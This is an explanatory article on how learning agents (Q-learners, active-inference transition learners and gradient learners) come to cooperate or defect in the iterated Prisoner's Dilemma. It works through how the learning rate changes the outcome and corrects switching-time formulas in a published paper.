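# Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma: Transition Learning, Reinforcement Learning and the Learning Rate

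## The game, the strategies and what a learning rate is

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round each player does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Biologists use the game to study how cooperation among selfish animals could arise, and economists use it to study rival firms that could undercut one another or keep prices high together. Much of the research compares fixed rules of play. Other research studies *learning agents*, which are programs or models of people that start without a settled rule and adjust their behaviour to what happens to them. Some pairs of learning agents settle into cooperation and others into defection, depending partly on the *learning rate*, the number that sets how far a single experience moves an agent's estimates or strategy.

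The question matters in practice because many firms now let algorithms set their prices. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) cites evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software spread after 2017. The software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it.

### One round and many

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the game in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection, the equilibrium prediction. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. Steven Kuhn tells this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

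In *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Demekas, Heins and Klein (2023) give the four possible outcomes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows the row player's payoffs with the customary letters T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for sucker.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 1 |
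| **Player defects** | T = 4 | P = 2 |

Defecting always scores one point more than cooperating. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects. A player who cares only about their own score therefore defects. When both players do this, each gets 2 points, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

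In a repeated game, defecting now can lower a player's later payoffs. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. Let γ, the discount factor, be the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. Steady cooperation is then worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + ⋯ = 3/(1 − γ). Defecting from the start gives 4 once and 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation gives the higher total whenever γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 30 for cooperation and 22 for defection.

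If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Most research therefore assumes a game with no known end. Kuhn notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it makes little mathematical difference whether γ stands for a discount on later payoffs or for the chance that another round follows.

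Cooperation is now possible but far from certain. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. The folk theorem shows that when future payoffs carry enough weight, there are equilibria with any level of cooperation from none to full. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) conclude in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that equilibrium analysis alone cannot predict which of these outcomes a population will reach. Predicting that also requires an account of how the players get there, which a model of learning can provide.

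### Rules with a memory of one round

A strategy can depend on the whole history of the game, but researchers often limit it to the last round. The player is then in one of four *game states*, written with the player's own move first: CC, CD, DC and DD. If a player is in DC, having defected while the opponent cooperated, that opponent is in CD.

A deterministic rule assigns one move to each of the four states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such rules. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, list all sixteen and calculate how often each cooperates against a copy of itself when both players have a very small chance of making the wrong move. Five of the sixteen appear repeatedly in work on learning agents.

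| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Cooperation with a copy, rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | 0 |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | 1/2 |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | 0 |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | C | D | D | C | 1 |
| Tit for tat | C | D | C | D | 1/2 |

Grim trigger usually means a rule that answers one defection with defection for the rest of the game, as Kuhn defines it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. With one round of memory, it becomes the rule that cooperates only after CC. Lose-shift seems an odd rule for a person to follow, and two players who use it alternate between DD and CC forever. The table includes it because some learners pass through it on the way to Pavlov.

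The last column of the table depends on what happens after a slip. Suppose players A and B have been cooperating, and A defects by accident in round 2. The states below are A's.

| Round | Two Pavlov players | Two tit-for-tat players | Two grim-trigger players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | CC | CC |
| 2 (A slips) | DC | DC | DC |
| 3 | DD | CD | DD |
| 4 | CC | DC | DD |
| 5 | CC | CD | DD |

After the slip, A is in DC and B is in CD, and Pavlov prescribes defection in both. That brings them to DD, where Pavlov prescribes cooperation, so both cooperate again by round 4. A earns 4 points from the slip and 2 in the next round, the same total as from two rounds of cooperation, while B gets 3 points instead of 6. At these payoffs, Pavlov's punishment only just cancels the gain from defecting, which affects when Pavlov is an equilibrium.

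After a single slip, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each. They fall into mutual defection only if a second slip comes at the wrong moment, although the LessWrong post *The Pavlov Strategy* says one slip is enough. Two grim trigger players do end up in mutual defection after one slip.

Nowak and Sigmund made the case for Pavlov with evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). Steady mutual cooperation emerged in 90% of their runs, and rules close to Pavlov dominated about 92% of those. Besides correcting mistakes, Pavlov exploits unconditional cooperators, because after DC it keeps defecting. It does badly against always defect, cooperating every other round and averaging 1.5 points to the defector's 3.

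### Three things an agent can learn

These rules are fixed, whereas a learning agent arrives at one of them or at something in between. Models differ in what the agent keeps track of as it learns.

An agent can learn which states are likely to follow from its moves, like the agents that Demekas and colleagues built. For each of the four states and each of its own two moves, such a *transition learner* holds a probability for every possible next state, and it plans with those probabilities. After a long run of mutual defection (DD), it expects that defecting again will lead back to DD. The model represents the opponent only through these probabilities. The agent starts with its preferences among the four states, so it only has to learn where each move leads.

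A *Q-learner* learns a value for each move without making the prediction. It keeps eight numbers, called *Q-values*, one for each move in each state. Each is a running estimate of the long-run payoff from making that move there. The Q-learner doesn't need a payoff matrix in advance because it learns from the payoffs it receives, but it doesn't represent why a move is good. If the opponent's strategy changes, the Q-learner can detect this only through a change in its own payoffs.

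Other agents adjust the strategy itself. Each of Wolfe and Plotkin's learners has one probability of cooperating after the other player has cooperated and another for after the other player has defected. At each step, the learner shifts both probabilities in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. This *gradient learner* keeps no values or predictions, but Wolfe and Plotkin have to assume that it can work out that direction.

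### The update and its rate

Much of learning theory rests on one piece of arithmetic:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × error

The error is the difference between what the agent observed and what it expected. If an agent estimates a 0.5 chance that its opponent will cooperate, and the opponent then cooperates, which counts as 1, the error is 0.5. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.55, and a rate of 0.5 moves it to 0.75. With a rate of 0 the estimate never changes, and with a rate of 1 it always equals the last observation.

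A constant rate gives recent experience more weight than old experience. At 0.1, the latest observation has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and one from ten rounds earlier about 0.035. A rate that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of observations so far, produces a plain average. The plain average is better if the environment doesn't change, because it settles on the right value while a constant rate leaves the estimate fluctuating around it. If the environment changes, old observations become misleading, and a constant rate lets the agent adapt. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, keep the rate constant for that reason.

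For a Q-learner the update reads

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the agent's move, r is the payoff it receives and s′ is the resulting state. The term max Q(s′, ·) is the higher of the two Q-values in the new state, and α is the learning rate. The bracket contains the error, which is the payoff plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the old estimate.

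Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.1, and the agent's estimate for defecting from CC is 25. It defects while the other player cooperates, receives 4 and moves to DC, where its best Q-value is 22. The observed total is 4 + 0.9 × 22 = 23.8, so the error is −1.2 and the new estimate is 24.88. With α = 0.5, the new estimate would be 24.4. The estimate falls even though the agent received the highest payoff in the game, because that payoff did not make up for the poorer state that followed.

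Meylahn and Schäfer multiply each payoff by 1 − γ, which keeps all Q-values between S and T and leaves the logic unchanged.

A Q-learner that always made its best-rated move might never find out what the other move is worth, so most versions sometimes explore by making the lower-rated move. Papers define the exploration rate ε differently. Bertrand and colleagues' agent explores with probability ε, whereas Meylahn and Schäfer's agents do so with probability ε/2. With ε at 0.1, the agent makes the lower-rated move about once every ten rounds in the first paper and once every twenty in the second.

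Learning rates are not directly comparable across kinds of agent either. In a transition learner, the rate, η, is the amount each observation adds to a tally. One observation therefore moves the estimate less as the tally grows, so an η of 0.3 does not produce the same learning speed as an α of 0.3. In a gradient learner, the rate, κ, multiplies the slope of the payoff rather than an error.

### A learning opponent is a moving target

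Against an opponent who never changes, the learning rate mainly determines how fast and how smoothly the agent learns. The game and the opponent together form a fixed environment, so every move in every state has a true long-run value. If the opponent is also learning, those values change as its behaviour changes. Each agent's moves depend on its estimates, which in turn depend on what the other agent did. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys the extra problems that arise when several agents learn at once.

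A toy example shows how the learning rate can change where the agents end up. Two agents are defecting against each other. Each estimates the chance that the other will cooperate, starting from 0.5, and tries cooperating once its estimate falls below 0.25, because the expected payoff from defecting is then too low. If both learn at a rate of 0.2, both estimates fall to 0.20 after four rounds, so in round 5 both cooperate and score 3 each.

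If the second agent's learning rate is 0.1 instead, it would need seven rounds to reach the threshold, so in round 5 the fast agent cooperates alone and gets 1. The slow agent gets 4, and its estimate of the probability that the other will cooperate rises from 0.33 to 0.40, further from the point at which it would have cooperated too. Each agent has been misled by the other's timing, and the pair may never reach CC. Changing one agent's learning rate changed which states occurred, and therefore what the agents could learn.

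Demekas and colleagues find much the same in their transition learners. When the two rates are equal, changing them only affects when cooperation begins, but unequal rates can leave the pair in permanent defection. Wolfe and Plotkin find the reverse in a population of gradient learners. With equal rates, everyone ends up playing always defect. With a wide enough spread of rates, the population settles on generous tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move but sometimes forgives a defection.

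### Copies and independent learners

How closely two learners stay synchronized also depends on how the researcher sets up the game. In *self-play* an agent plays a copy of itself. Bertrand and colleagues do this with a single table of Q-values. Both players look up their moves in it, each reading the state from its own side, and the program updates it from the first player's experience. Without exploration, two such players always make the same move from CC or DD, so a game that starts in one of those states never reaches CD or DC. When the table comes to rank cooperation above defection in DD, both players switch in the same round, so neither cooperates alone as in the toy example.

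Demekas and colleagues' basic agents keep separate estimates, but they start out identical and choose without randomness, so they behave as if they shared one table until the researchers give them different learning rates.

Meylahn and Schäfer's two Q-learners are fully independent. Each has its own table, with starting values drawn at random between S and T, and explores on its own. Each can hold any of the sixteen rules, so there are 256 possible pairings, and in 240 of them the players follow different rules. One may have reached Pavlov while the other still defects every round. A proof that copies learn to cooperate therefore needs further argument before it applies to independent learners. Two petrol stations that buy the same pricing software but each train it on their own sales are independent learners.

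## Two identical agents that learn transition probabilities

The transition learners that Demekas and colleagues built are the simplest example of how learning can turn defection into cooperation. Both agents start with the same estimates, learn at the same rate and choose their actions deterministically. They defect for a while, then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and finally cooperate permanently.

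The agents use *active inference*, a framework from theoretical neuroscience that treats perception, learning and action as problems of statistical inference. Each agent keeps a model of how one situation leads to another. It represents its goals as a probability distribution over outcomes and picks the move whose predicted outcomes are closest to that distribution. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this requires only a small table and some arithmetic that a reader can check by hand.

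### The table of transitions

The agent's table of probabilities has 32 entries, one for each combination of current state (the last round's outcome), move and next state. Half are always zero, because an agent that cooperates can't land in DC or DD, and an agent that defects can't land in CC or CD. The other 16 form eight pairs, one for each current state and move the agent is about to make. Each pair gives the probabilities that the other player will cooperate or defect.

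That last condition is unusual because the players choose at the same moment, so neither move can influence the other. Yet the table has separate estimates of how likely the other player is to cooperate if the agent cooperates and if it defects. After the agent defects and sees the other player's move, it updates only the estimate for defection.

The agent stores its estimates as *pseudo-counts*, which represent how often it has seen each transition, including imagined observations from before the game. Each pseudo-count starts at 0.5, so each pair initially adds up to 1. The agent divides a pseudo-count by the total of its pair to get a probability, so all the estimates start at 0.5.

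The agents always see correctly what the other player did. The paper defines a parameter for misperception, such as mistaking cooperation for defection, but the simulations leave it out. Because no mistakes occur in these games, the pair never needs Pavlov's ability to recover from them.

### How one round changes an estimate

After each round, the agent adds η, the learning rate, to the pseudo-count of the transition it has just seen. Suppose η is 0.3, the last state was DD, and both players defect again. The pseudo-count for reaching DD by defecting from DD rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the pseudo-count for reaching DC stays at 0.5. The estimated chance of DC falls from 0.5 to 0.5/1.3 ≈ 0.38.

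If the agent has made the same move in the same state n times, and the other player cooperated m of those times, the estimated chance of cooperation is

p = (0.5 + ηm) / (1 + ηn)

As in the previous section, each update is a rate times an error, but here the rate shrinks as observations accumulate. The n-th observation moves the estimate by η/(1 + ηn) times the error, which is the gap between the estimate and what happened. With η at 0.3, the first observation closes 23% of that gap, the ninth 8% and the hundredth 1%.

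Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by η gives the estimate (0.5/η + m)/(1/η + n). An agent would get the same estimate by starting with 1/η imagined observations, split evenly between the two outcomes, and counting each real observation as one. The starting belief is equivalent to about 3.3 observations at η = 0.3 and 100 at η = 0.01, so the learning rate is the inverse of the agent's confidence in its starting belief. *Demonstrating the Continual Learning Capabilities and Practical Application of Discrete-Time Active Inference* (2024) also interprets the starting counts as the agent's confidence in each outcome before it has any data.

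A transition learner gives all its observations equal weight, unlike a Q-learner with a constant α. A high η weakens its starting belief but doesn't shorten its memory. After a few hundred rounds in the same state, it would be slow to adjust to a change in its opponent, whether η is high or low.

In other active-inference models, the agent has to infer the state. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives the rule for that case, which increases each count by the agent's degree of belief that the transition took place. The rule then only approximates correct Bayesian updating. The Prisoner's Dilemma agents see every state, so for them the rule is ordinary Bayesian counting.

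### How the agent scores a move

Demekas and colleagues give the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD the values 3, 1, 4 and 2. These are the payoffs from the previous section, but the model uses them as logarithms of probabilities. Raising e to each value and dividing by the total gives a preferred distribution of about 24% CC, 3% CD, 64% DC and 9% DD. The agent tries to make its outcomes resemble that distribution.

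To choose a move, the agent predicts the distribution of next states and measures its distance from the preferred one. This distance is the *expected free energy*, and the agent makes the move for which it is lowest. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the standard formula for the distance: take the log of each outcome's predicted probability, subtract the log of its preferred probability, and average the differences using the predicted probabilities as weights. Apart from a constant that is the same for both moves, the terms regroup into

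expected free energy = −(expected log-preference + entropy of the predicted outcomes)

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a prediction is. For two outcomes with probabilities y and 1 − y, it is H(y) = −y ln y − (1 − y) ln(1 − y). It is 0 when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when the two are equally likely. The expression in brackets, called the *score* here, is easier to work with, and the agent makes the move with the higher score.

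A move's score is therefore its expected payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus arises because the goal is a distribution, and an agent that wants 64% DC and 9% DD doesn't want DC every time. Defecting would score 4 if the agent were certain it would lead to DC, but 4.13 if it had an 88% chance of leading to DC and a 12% chance of leading to DD, even though the expected payoff is lower. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) describes the entropy term as stopping such an agent from making its outcomes fully predictable. The agent maximizes expected payoff only when its preferences are sharp enough to outweigh the entropy.

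Expected free energy usually has a second part, *ambiguity*, which penalizes states that are hard to identify from what the agent observes. These agents identify every state with certainty, so their ambiguity is zero. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) shows that the remaining part is very close to KL control, an older method from control theory. The cooperation that follows is therefore not specific to active inference, and any agent that kept the same table and measured the same distance would behave identically.

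The bonus also differs from curiosity because an agent gets it for any uncertain outcome, even a coin toss that could teach it nothing useful. Many active-inference models add a separate term that rewards an agent for improving its own model. Demekas and colleagues leave it out and suggest it for future work. With that term, a move the agent had never tried would probably become attractive sooner.

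The agents plan one round ahead. They score the two possible next states for each move and don't consider what might follow.

### Steady defection

In the first round all the estimates are 0.5. Cooperating leads to CC or CD with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 2 and a score of 2 + 0.693 = 2.693. Defecting leads to DC or DD, for an expected payoff of 3 and a score of 3.693, so both agents defect.

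From then on the state is DD. Let y be the estimated chance that defecting from DD leads to DC. After t rounds in which both have defected from DD, y = 0.5/(1 + ηt). The score for defecting is

4y + 2(1 − y) + H(y) = 2 + 2y + H(y)

The score for cooperating stays at 2 + ln 2, because neither agent has tried it. Cooperation becomes the better move when

2y + H(y) < ln 2

The table shows the approach to that point at η = 0.3, the rate in the paper's main example. The score for cooperating is 2.69 throughout.

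| Defections from DD so far | Estimated chance of DC (y) | Expected payoff of defecting | Entropy | Score for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.77 | 0.67 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 2.53 | 0.58 | 3.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 0.50 | 2.90 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 2.29 | 0.42 | 2.71 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 2.27 | 0.40 | 2.67 |

The two sides of the condition are equal at y ≈ 0.142. Putting that into y = 0.5/(1 + ηt) gives the time of the first switch, which the paper calls τ1:

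τ1 ≈ 2.52/η

At η = 0.3 this is 8.4 rounds. An agent can't switch partway through a round, so both agents defect nine times and cooperate in the tenth.

The logarithms in the entropy prevent a formula for τ1 in terms of the payoffs, so Demekas and colleagues replaced them with a simple polynomial and solved the resulting quadratic equation. With these payoffs, their formula gives τ1 ≈ 2.79/η, or 9.3 rounds at η = 0.3. This is about 11% too late, a reasonable error for a formula that also works for other payoffs.

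At the switch, the agent still expects a higher payoff from defecting, 2.27 against 2.00. It cooperates because the outcome of cooperating is more uncertain, and the extra entropy, 0.30, slightly outweighs the 0.27 it expects to lose.

### Alternation

Since the two agents are identical, both cooperate in round 10 and reach CC. Neither has been in that state before, so every estimate for it is still 0.5. The scores there are the same as in the first round, 3.69 for defecting and 2.69 for cooperating, so both defect and return to DD.

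The agents have now cooperated from DD once and reached CC. This raises their estimated chance that cooperating from DD leads to CC from 0.50 to 0.62, which lifts the score of cooperating from 2.69 to 2.90. Defecting from DD still scores 2.67, so they cooperate again and return to CC. Each further visit to DD gives them more evidence for cooperating there.

In CC, the agents have to learn again what they learned in the first nine rounds, because their table has separate entries for each state and their experience of defecting from DD does not affect what they expect from defecting in CC. They defect from CC nine times, and each time they reach DD instead of DC. The estimated chance of DC follows the same path as before, and after the ninth defection the score for defecting from CC is 2.67, below the 2.69 for cooperating.

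The table gives the whole sequence at η = 0.3, for a game that opens in DD.

| Rounds | What both agents do | Average payoff | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Defect | 2 | Defecting from DD leads to DD |
| 10 to 27 | Cooperate in even rounds, defect in odd rounds | 2.5 | Cooperating from DD leads to CC; defecting from CC leads to DD |
| 28 onwards | Cooperate | 3 | Cooperating from CC leads to CC |

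The last phase cannot end. Cooperating from CC always leads to CC, so the score of cooperating rises well above 2.69, to about 3.13, and then drifts down towards 3 as the agents become certain of the outcome and the entropy bonus disappears. The score of defecting from CC stays at 2.67 because the agents no longer do it.

### When lasting cooperation begins

The paper gives conflicting accounts of τ2, the time of the second switch, after which the agents always cooperate. The main text and the appendix give τ2 = (3/2)R1/η. Since the paper has τ1 = R1/η, this makes τ2 one and a half times τ1. The caption to a plot of simulated and predicted switching times instead gives τ2 = τ1 + R2/η, with R2 = (3/2)R1, which makes τ2 two and a half times τ1.

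The paper's own update rule gives a third answer. To stop defecting from CC, an agent needs as many observations as it needed to stop defecting from DD. It visits CC only every other round, so collecting them takes twice as long. The alternation therefore lasts 2τ1, and lasting cooperation begins at

τ2 ≈ 3τ1 ≈ 7.55/η

The error appears to be in the last line of the derivation. The appendix correctly reduces the second switch to the equation already solved for the first, with the same y. For the first switch, 1/y − 2 equals 2ητ1, which is 2R1. For the second, it equals η(τ2 − τ1), so the gap between the switches must be 2R1/η. Adding τ1 = R1/η gives τ2 = 3R1/η. The printed result would follow if the gap were R1/2η.

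| Version | τ2 as a multiple of τ1 | τ2 at η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in the text and appendix | 1.5 | 12.6 rounds |
| Figure caption | 2.5 | 21.0 rounds |
| Update rule | 3 | 25.2 rounds |

If we count round by round, as in the previous subsection, the last defection is in round 27, in line with the update rule. The small difference comes from rounding up to whole observations in each phase.

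The paper's simulations are also evidence against the printed formula. One figure shows an agent's beliefs at rounds 10, 20 and 150 with η = 0.3, as examples of the three phases. If the agents settled into cooperation around round 13, round 20 would belong to the last phase and the figure would have no example of alternation. Round 20 falls within the alternation whether τ2 is 21 or 25, so the figure is consistent with both the caption and the update rule.

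The published version contains the same error, with the same formula for τ2 and the same caption. Demekas and colleagues published the paper as a chapter of *Active Inference* (edited by Buckley, Cialfi and colleagues, 2024), the proceedings of a 2023 workshop in Ghent. The organizers chose 17 of 34 submissions by double-blind review.

Two smaller errors could confuse a reader following the derivation. The text places the second switch at the point where an agent that defects from CC considers DC less likely than DD. That is already true after one observation, when the estimates become 0.38 and 0.62, but the switch requires the estimated probability of DC to fall to about 14%. The inequality in the explanation of why the agents defect at first is also reversed. As printed, it requires cooperation to have the higher expected payoff at the start, but with these payoffs it has the lower one.

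None of this affects the paper's qualitative account. The three phases occur in the order it describes, and τ2 is indeed proportional to τ1, with a factor of 3.

### What the learning rate changes

When both agents have the same learning rate η, changing it affects only when the switches happen. Every estimate in the table depends on η only through ηn, where n is the number of observations. Halving η therefore doubles the number of observations an agent needs to reach the same estimate, but the agent still makes the same moves in the same order. The two agents have identical tables, so they reach each switch in the same round.

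The table gives the exact rounds for five learning rates.

| η | Observations the starting belief is worth | First cooperation | Lasting cooperation from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | Round 253 | Round 757 |
| 0.1 | 10 | Round 27 | Round 79 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | Round 10 | Round 28 |
| 1 | 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | Round 2 | Round 4 |

Above η ≈ 2.5, one bad experience is enough to change the agent's move, and the pair can't learn any faster. These two agents don't overshoot or get stuck at any learning rate. Demekas and colleagues therefore treat the time to cooperation as something the researcher can set rather than a measure of how well the model performs.

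Slow learning still lowers both agents' scores, because each earns one point less in a round of mutual defection than in a round of mutual cooperation. At η = 0.3 there are 18 rounds of mutual defection, nine in the first phase and nine during the alternation. At η = 0.01 there are 504. In a game of 200 rounds, two agents with η = 0.01 would never cooperate, so the learning rate can determine whether any cooperation occurs in a short game.

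### What sets off the first cooperation

In DD, an agent without the entropy term would maximize its expected payoff, which is 2 + 2y for defecting and 2 for cooperating. Defecting is better as long as y is above zero, and y = 0.5/(1 + ηt) never reaches zero. With these payoffs, the agent would defect forever, whatever its learning rate.

This depends on a coincidence in the payoffs. An untried cooperative move has an expected payoff halfway between R and S, which is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the payoff P for mutual defection. With T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0, another common choice, untried cooperation is worth 1.5, more than the 1 point from mutual defection. An agent that maximized expected payoff would then switch once its estimate of DC fell below 0.125, at 3/η. The entropy term would make the switch happen earlier, at about 1.8/η, but wouldn't be necessary for it.

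Some payoffs also make cooperation impossible for these agents. As y approaches zero, the score for defecting from DD falls towards P, while the score for cooperating stays at (R + S)/2 + ln 2. If P is higher than that, the agents never switch to cooperating. Raising P from 2 to 2.8 with the other payoffs unchanged is enough, since the score for cooperating is 2.693. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both players are better off under mutual cooperation. Demekas and colleagues write that they derived the critical times for any setting of the preferences, but for some settings those times don't exist.

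The strength of the preferences also matters. The paper multiplies the four values by a parameter β, which changes how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another but not the order of its preferences. This scaling would make no difference to an agent that maximizes expected payoff, but for these agents it changes the size of the entropy bonus relative to the payoffs. Solving the switching condition again for several values of β gives the following times.

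| β | First switch (τ1) | Rounds at η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5/η | 5.1 |
| 1 | 2.5/η | 8.4 |
| 2 | 4.3/η | 14.2 |
| 10 | 16.7/η | 55.7 |

In the paper's simulations, too, a higher β delays cooperation. As preferences become very sharp, the agent approaches a maximizer of expected payoff and the delay grows without bound. Two pairs of agents can therefore learn at the same speed and play what most game theorists would call the same game, yet one pair may start cooperating ten times later than the other.

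The agents need the entropy bonus only for their first few attempts at cooperation. At η = 0.3, after one success from DD, they expect 2.23 from cooperating in that state and 2.27 from defecting, so they need the bonus once more. After the second success they expect 2.38 from cooperating, and expected payoff alone favours it. At lower learning rates this takes more successes. By the end of the alternation, they expect 2.73 from cooperating and 2.27 from defecting. In other kinds of learner, random exploration or optimistic starting values prompt the first attempts instead.

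### Why identical moves produce cooperation

The usual explanation for cooperation in the repeated game is that players fear retaliation. Demekas and colleagues similarly expected their agents to learn to predict "revenge from defection" and to cooperate as a result.

The agents can't reason that way because they look only one round ahead. Retaliation comes in the round after a defection, so their planning doesn't include it. The discount factor γ doesn't appear in the model.

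Each agent learns that the other's move always matches its own in the same round. When one defects from CC, the other does too, because it has the same table and makes the same calculation. The first agent records that defecting from CC leads to DD. When it cooperates, the other also cooperates. After enough rounds, defecting leads to DD, worth 2, and cooperating leads to CC, worth 3. DC, the outcome that makes defection tempting, has become so unlikely that it no longer affects the choice.

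The lesson is true for these two agents. A player who is certain to face its own move is choosing between payoffs of 3 and 2, so cooperating is the right choice even in a single round. But the agent's move is evidence of what the other will do and does not influence it. The correlation comes from how the researchers set up the pair.

The table's design makes it possible to learn this correlation. A designer who assumed that the two players choose independently would naturally have the agent keep only one estimate per state, the chance y that the other player will cooperate, and use it for both of its own moves. Cooperating would then score 1 + 2y + H(y) and defecting 2 + 2y + H(y). Since the entropy bonus H(y) is the same for both moves, defecting would always score one point more, and two such agents would defect forever despite being identical.

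So besides the entropy bonus, cooperation requires that the agents be alike enough to move together and that each treat its own move as information about the other's. Demekas and colleagues describe their agents as tracking the *joint* state of the game, which matters here because the agents do not model an opponent who could decide differently.

The same design makes the agent oddly optimistic. After the other player has defected nine times in a row, the agent still estimates a 0.5 chance that the other player will cooperate next time if the agent itself cooperates. It counts the nine defections only as evidence about what happens when it defects, whereas most people would take them as evidence about the other player's character. The agent acts on the unchanged 0.5 estimate in round 10.

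Against a copy, the guess is right, and the copy cooperates in the same round that the agent first does. If the two agents have different learning rates or choose with some randomness, their moves don't always match, and eventual cooperation is no longer guaranteed.

### How much of Pavlov the agents learn

Demekas and colleagues conclude that their agents have learned Pavlov. To check this, they let a pair settle into cooperation, switched off learning in one agent and had it play an opponent that moved at random. This put the agent in CD and DC, the two states it had never been in, and it defected in both, as Pavlov prescribes.

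The trained agent was bound to defect after CD and DC. Two identical agents always make the same move, so they never reach those states while learning, and all the estimates for them stay at their starting value of 0.5. With all estimates at 0.5 the agent defects, as it did in the first round, so an agent that had never played would defect there too. The test confirms what the trained agent would do in each of the four states, but only its responses to CC and DD come from experience.

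A new agent's strategy is to always defect, since defecting has the higher score in every state. Learning then changes one response at a time.

| Stage | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D | D | D | D | Always defect |
| After the first switch | D | D | D | C | Lose-shift |
| After the second switch | C | D | D | C | Pavlov |

In the lose-shift stage, the agents alternate until they learn to stay in CC. Q-learners that play against a copy of themselves can go through the same three stages.

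The agents arrive at Pavlov partly because of their initial beliefs. Demekas and colleagues gave every transition the same pseudo-count, which, with these payoffs, makes defection the default in any unfamiliar state. Suppose they had instead given the agents a strong initial belief that, after CD or DC, the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates and defects if it defects. The agents would have played each other exactly as before, through the same 28 rounds, because they would never have used those beliefs. But they would have ended up cooperating after every state, so an opponent that always defected could have taken advantage of them until they learned better.

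Playing a random opponent also shows the limits of what the agent has learned. The random player's move doesn't depend on the agent's, so defecting earns one point more than cooperating in every round. Before training, when the agent still defected in every state, it would have averaged 3 points against this opponent. After training, it cooperates in about half the rounds and averages 2.5. In training, it learned that its own move and the other player's are correlated, which is true when it plays a copy of itself but not when it plays a random opponent.

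## The same agents with different learning rates or noisy choices

Two identical transition learners end up cooperating because they always make the same move. They lose that guarantee if one learns faster than the other, or if they choose with some randomness. Demekas and colleagues found that with unequal learning rates, many pairs defect forever. Adding randomness lets more pairs cooperate on average, but makes their cooperation less secure.

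### The faster learner tries first

Let p be an agent's estimate, in DD, of the chance that the other player cooperates if it cooperates, and y the same chance if it defects. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperating scores 1 + 2p + H(p) and defecting scores 2 + 2y + H(y), where H is the entropy bonus. The agent therefore cooperates when

2p + H(p) > 1 + 2y + H(y)

As in the identical pair, an agent that has never cooperated first does so when mutual defection has pushed its y below 0.142, which takes about 2.52/η defections. The faster learner reaches this threshold first, so it cooperates alone and earns 1 point. It then lowers its p, so cooperating looks worse to it. The slower learner earns 4 points and raises its y, so defecting looks better to it.

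Suppose the learning rates are 0.3 and 0.2 and the game opens in DD. The faster agent cooperates in round 10, after nine defections. The slower agent needs 13 defections before it cooperates, so it defects in that round. That outcome lowers the faster agent's p from 0.50 to 0.38 and its score for cooperating from 2.69 to 2.44. The slower agent's y rises to 0.23, whereas another mutual defection would have lowered it to 0.17.

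The players are now in CD and DC, where neither has any experience, so both defect and return to DD. After nine more defections from DD, the faster agent's score for defecting is below 2.44, so it cooperates again in round 21. The slower agent's y is then 0.146, just above the threshold, so it defects, earns another 4 points, and its y rises to 0.18. If the faster agent had waited one more round, the slower one would have joined it in round 22.

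The update rule shows how much a lone attempt sets the other player back. Suppose an agent has never cooperated from DD, and m of its defections there have met cooperation. It first cooperates once its number of defections from DD reaches

2.52/η + 7.04m

Each lone attempt by its partner to cooperate thus leads to about seven more defections, whatever the agent's learning rate. The next table shows the pair's play to the end.

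| Round | Who cooperates alone | That agent's p afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Faster | 0.38 |
| 21 | Faster | 0.31 |
| 30 | Slower | 0.42 |
| 47 | Slower | 0.36 |
| 73 | Slower | 0.31 |
| 118 | Slower | 0.28 |
| 149 | Faster | 0.26 |
| 264 | Slower | 0.25 |
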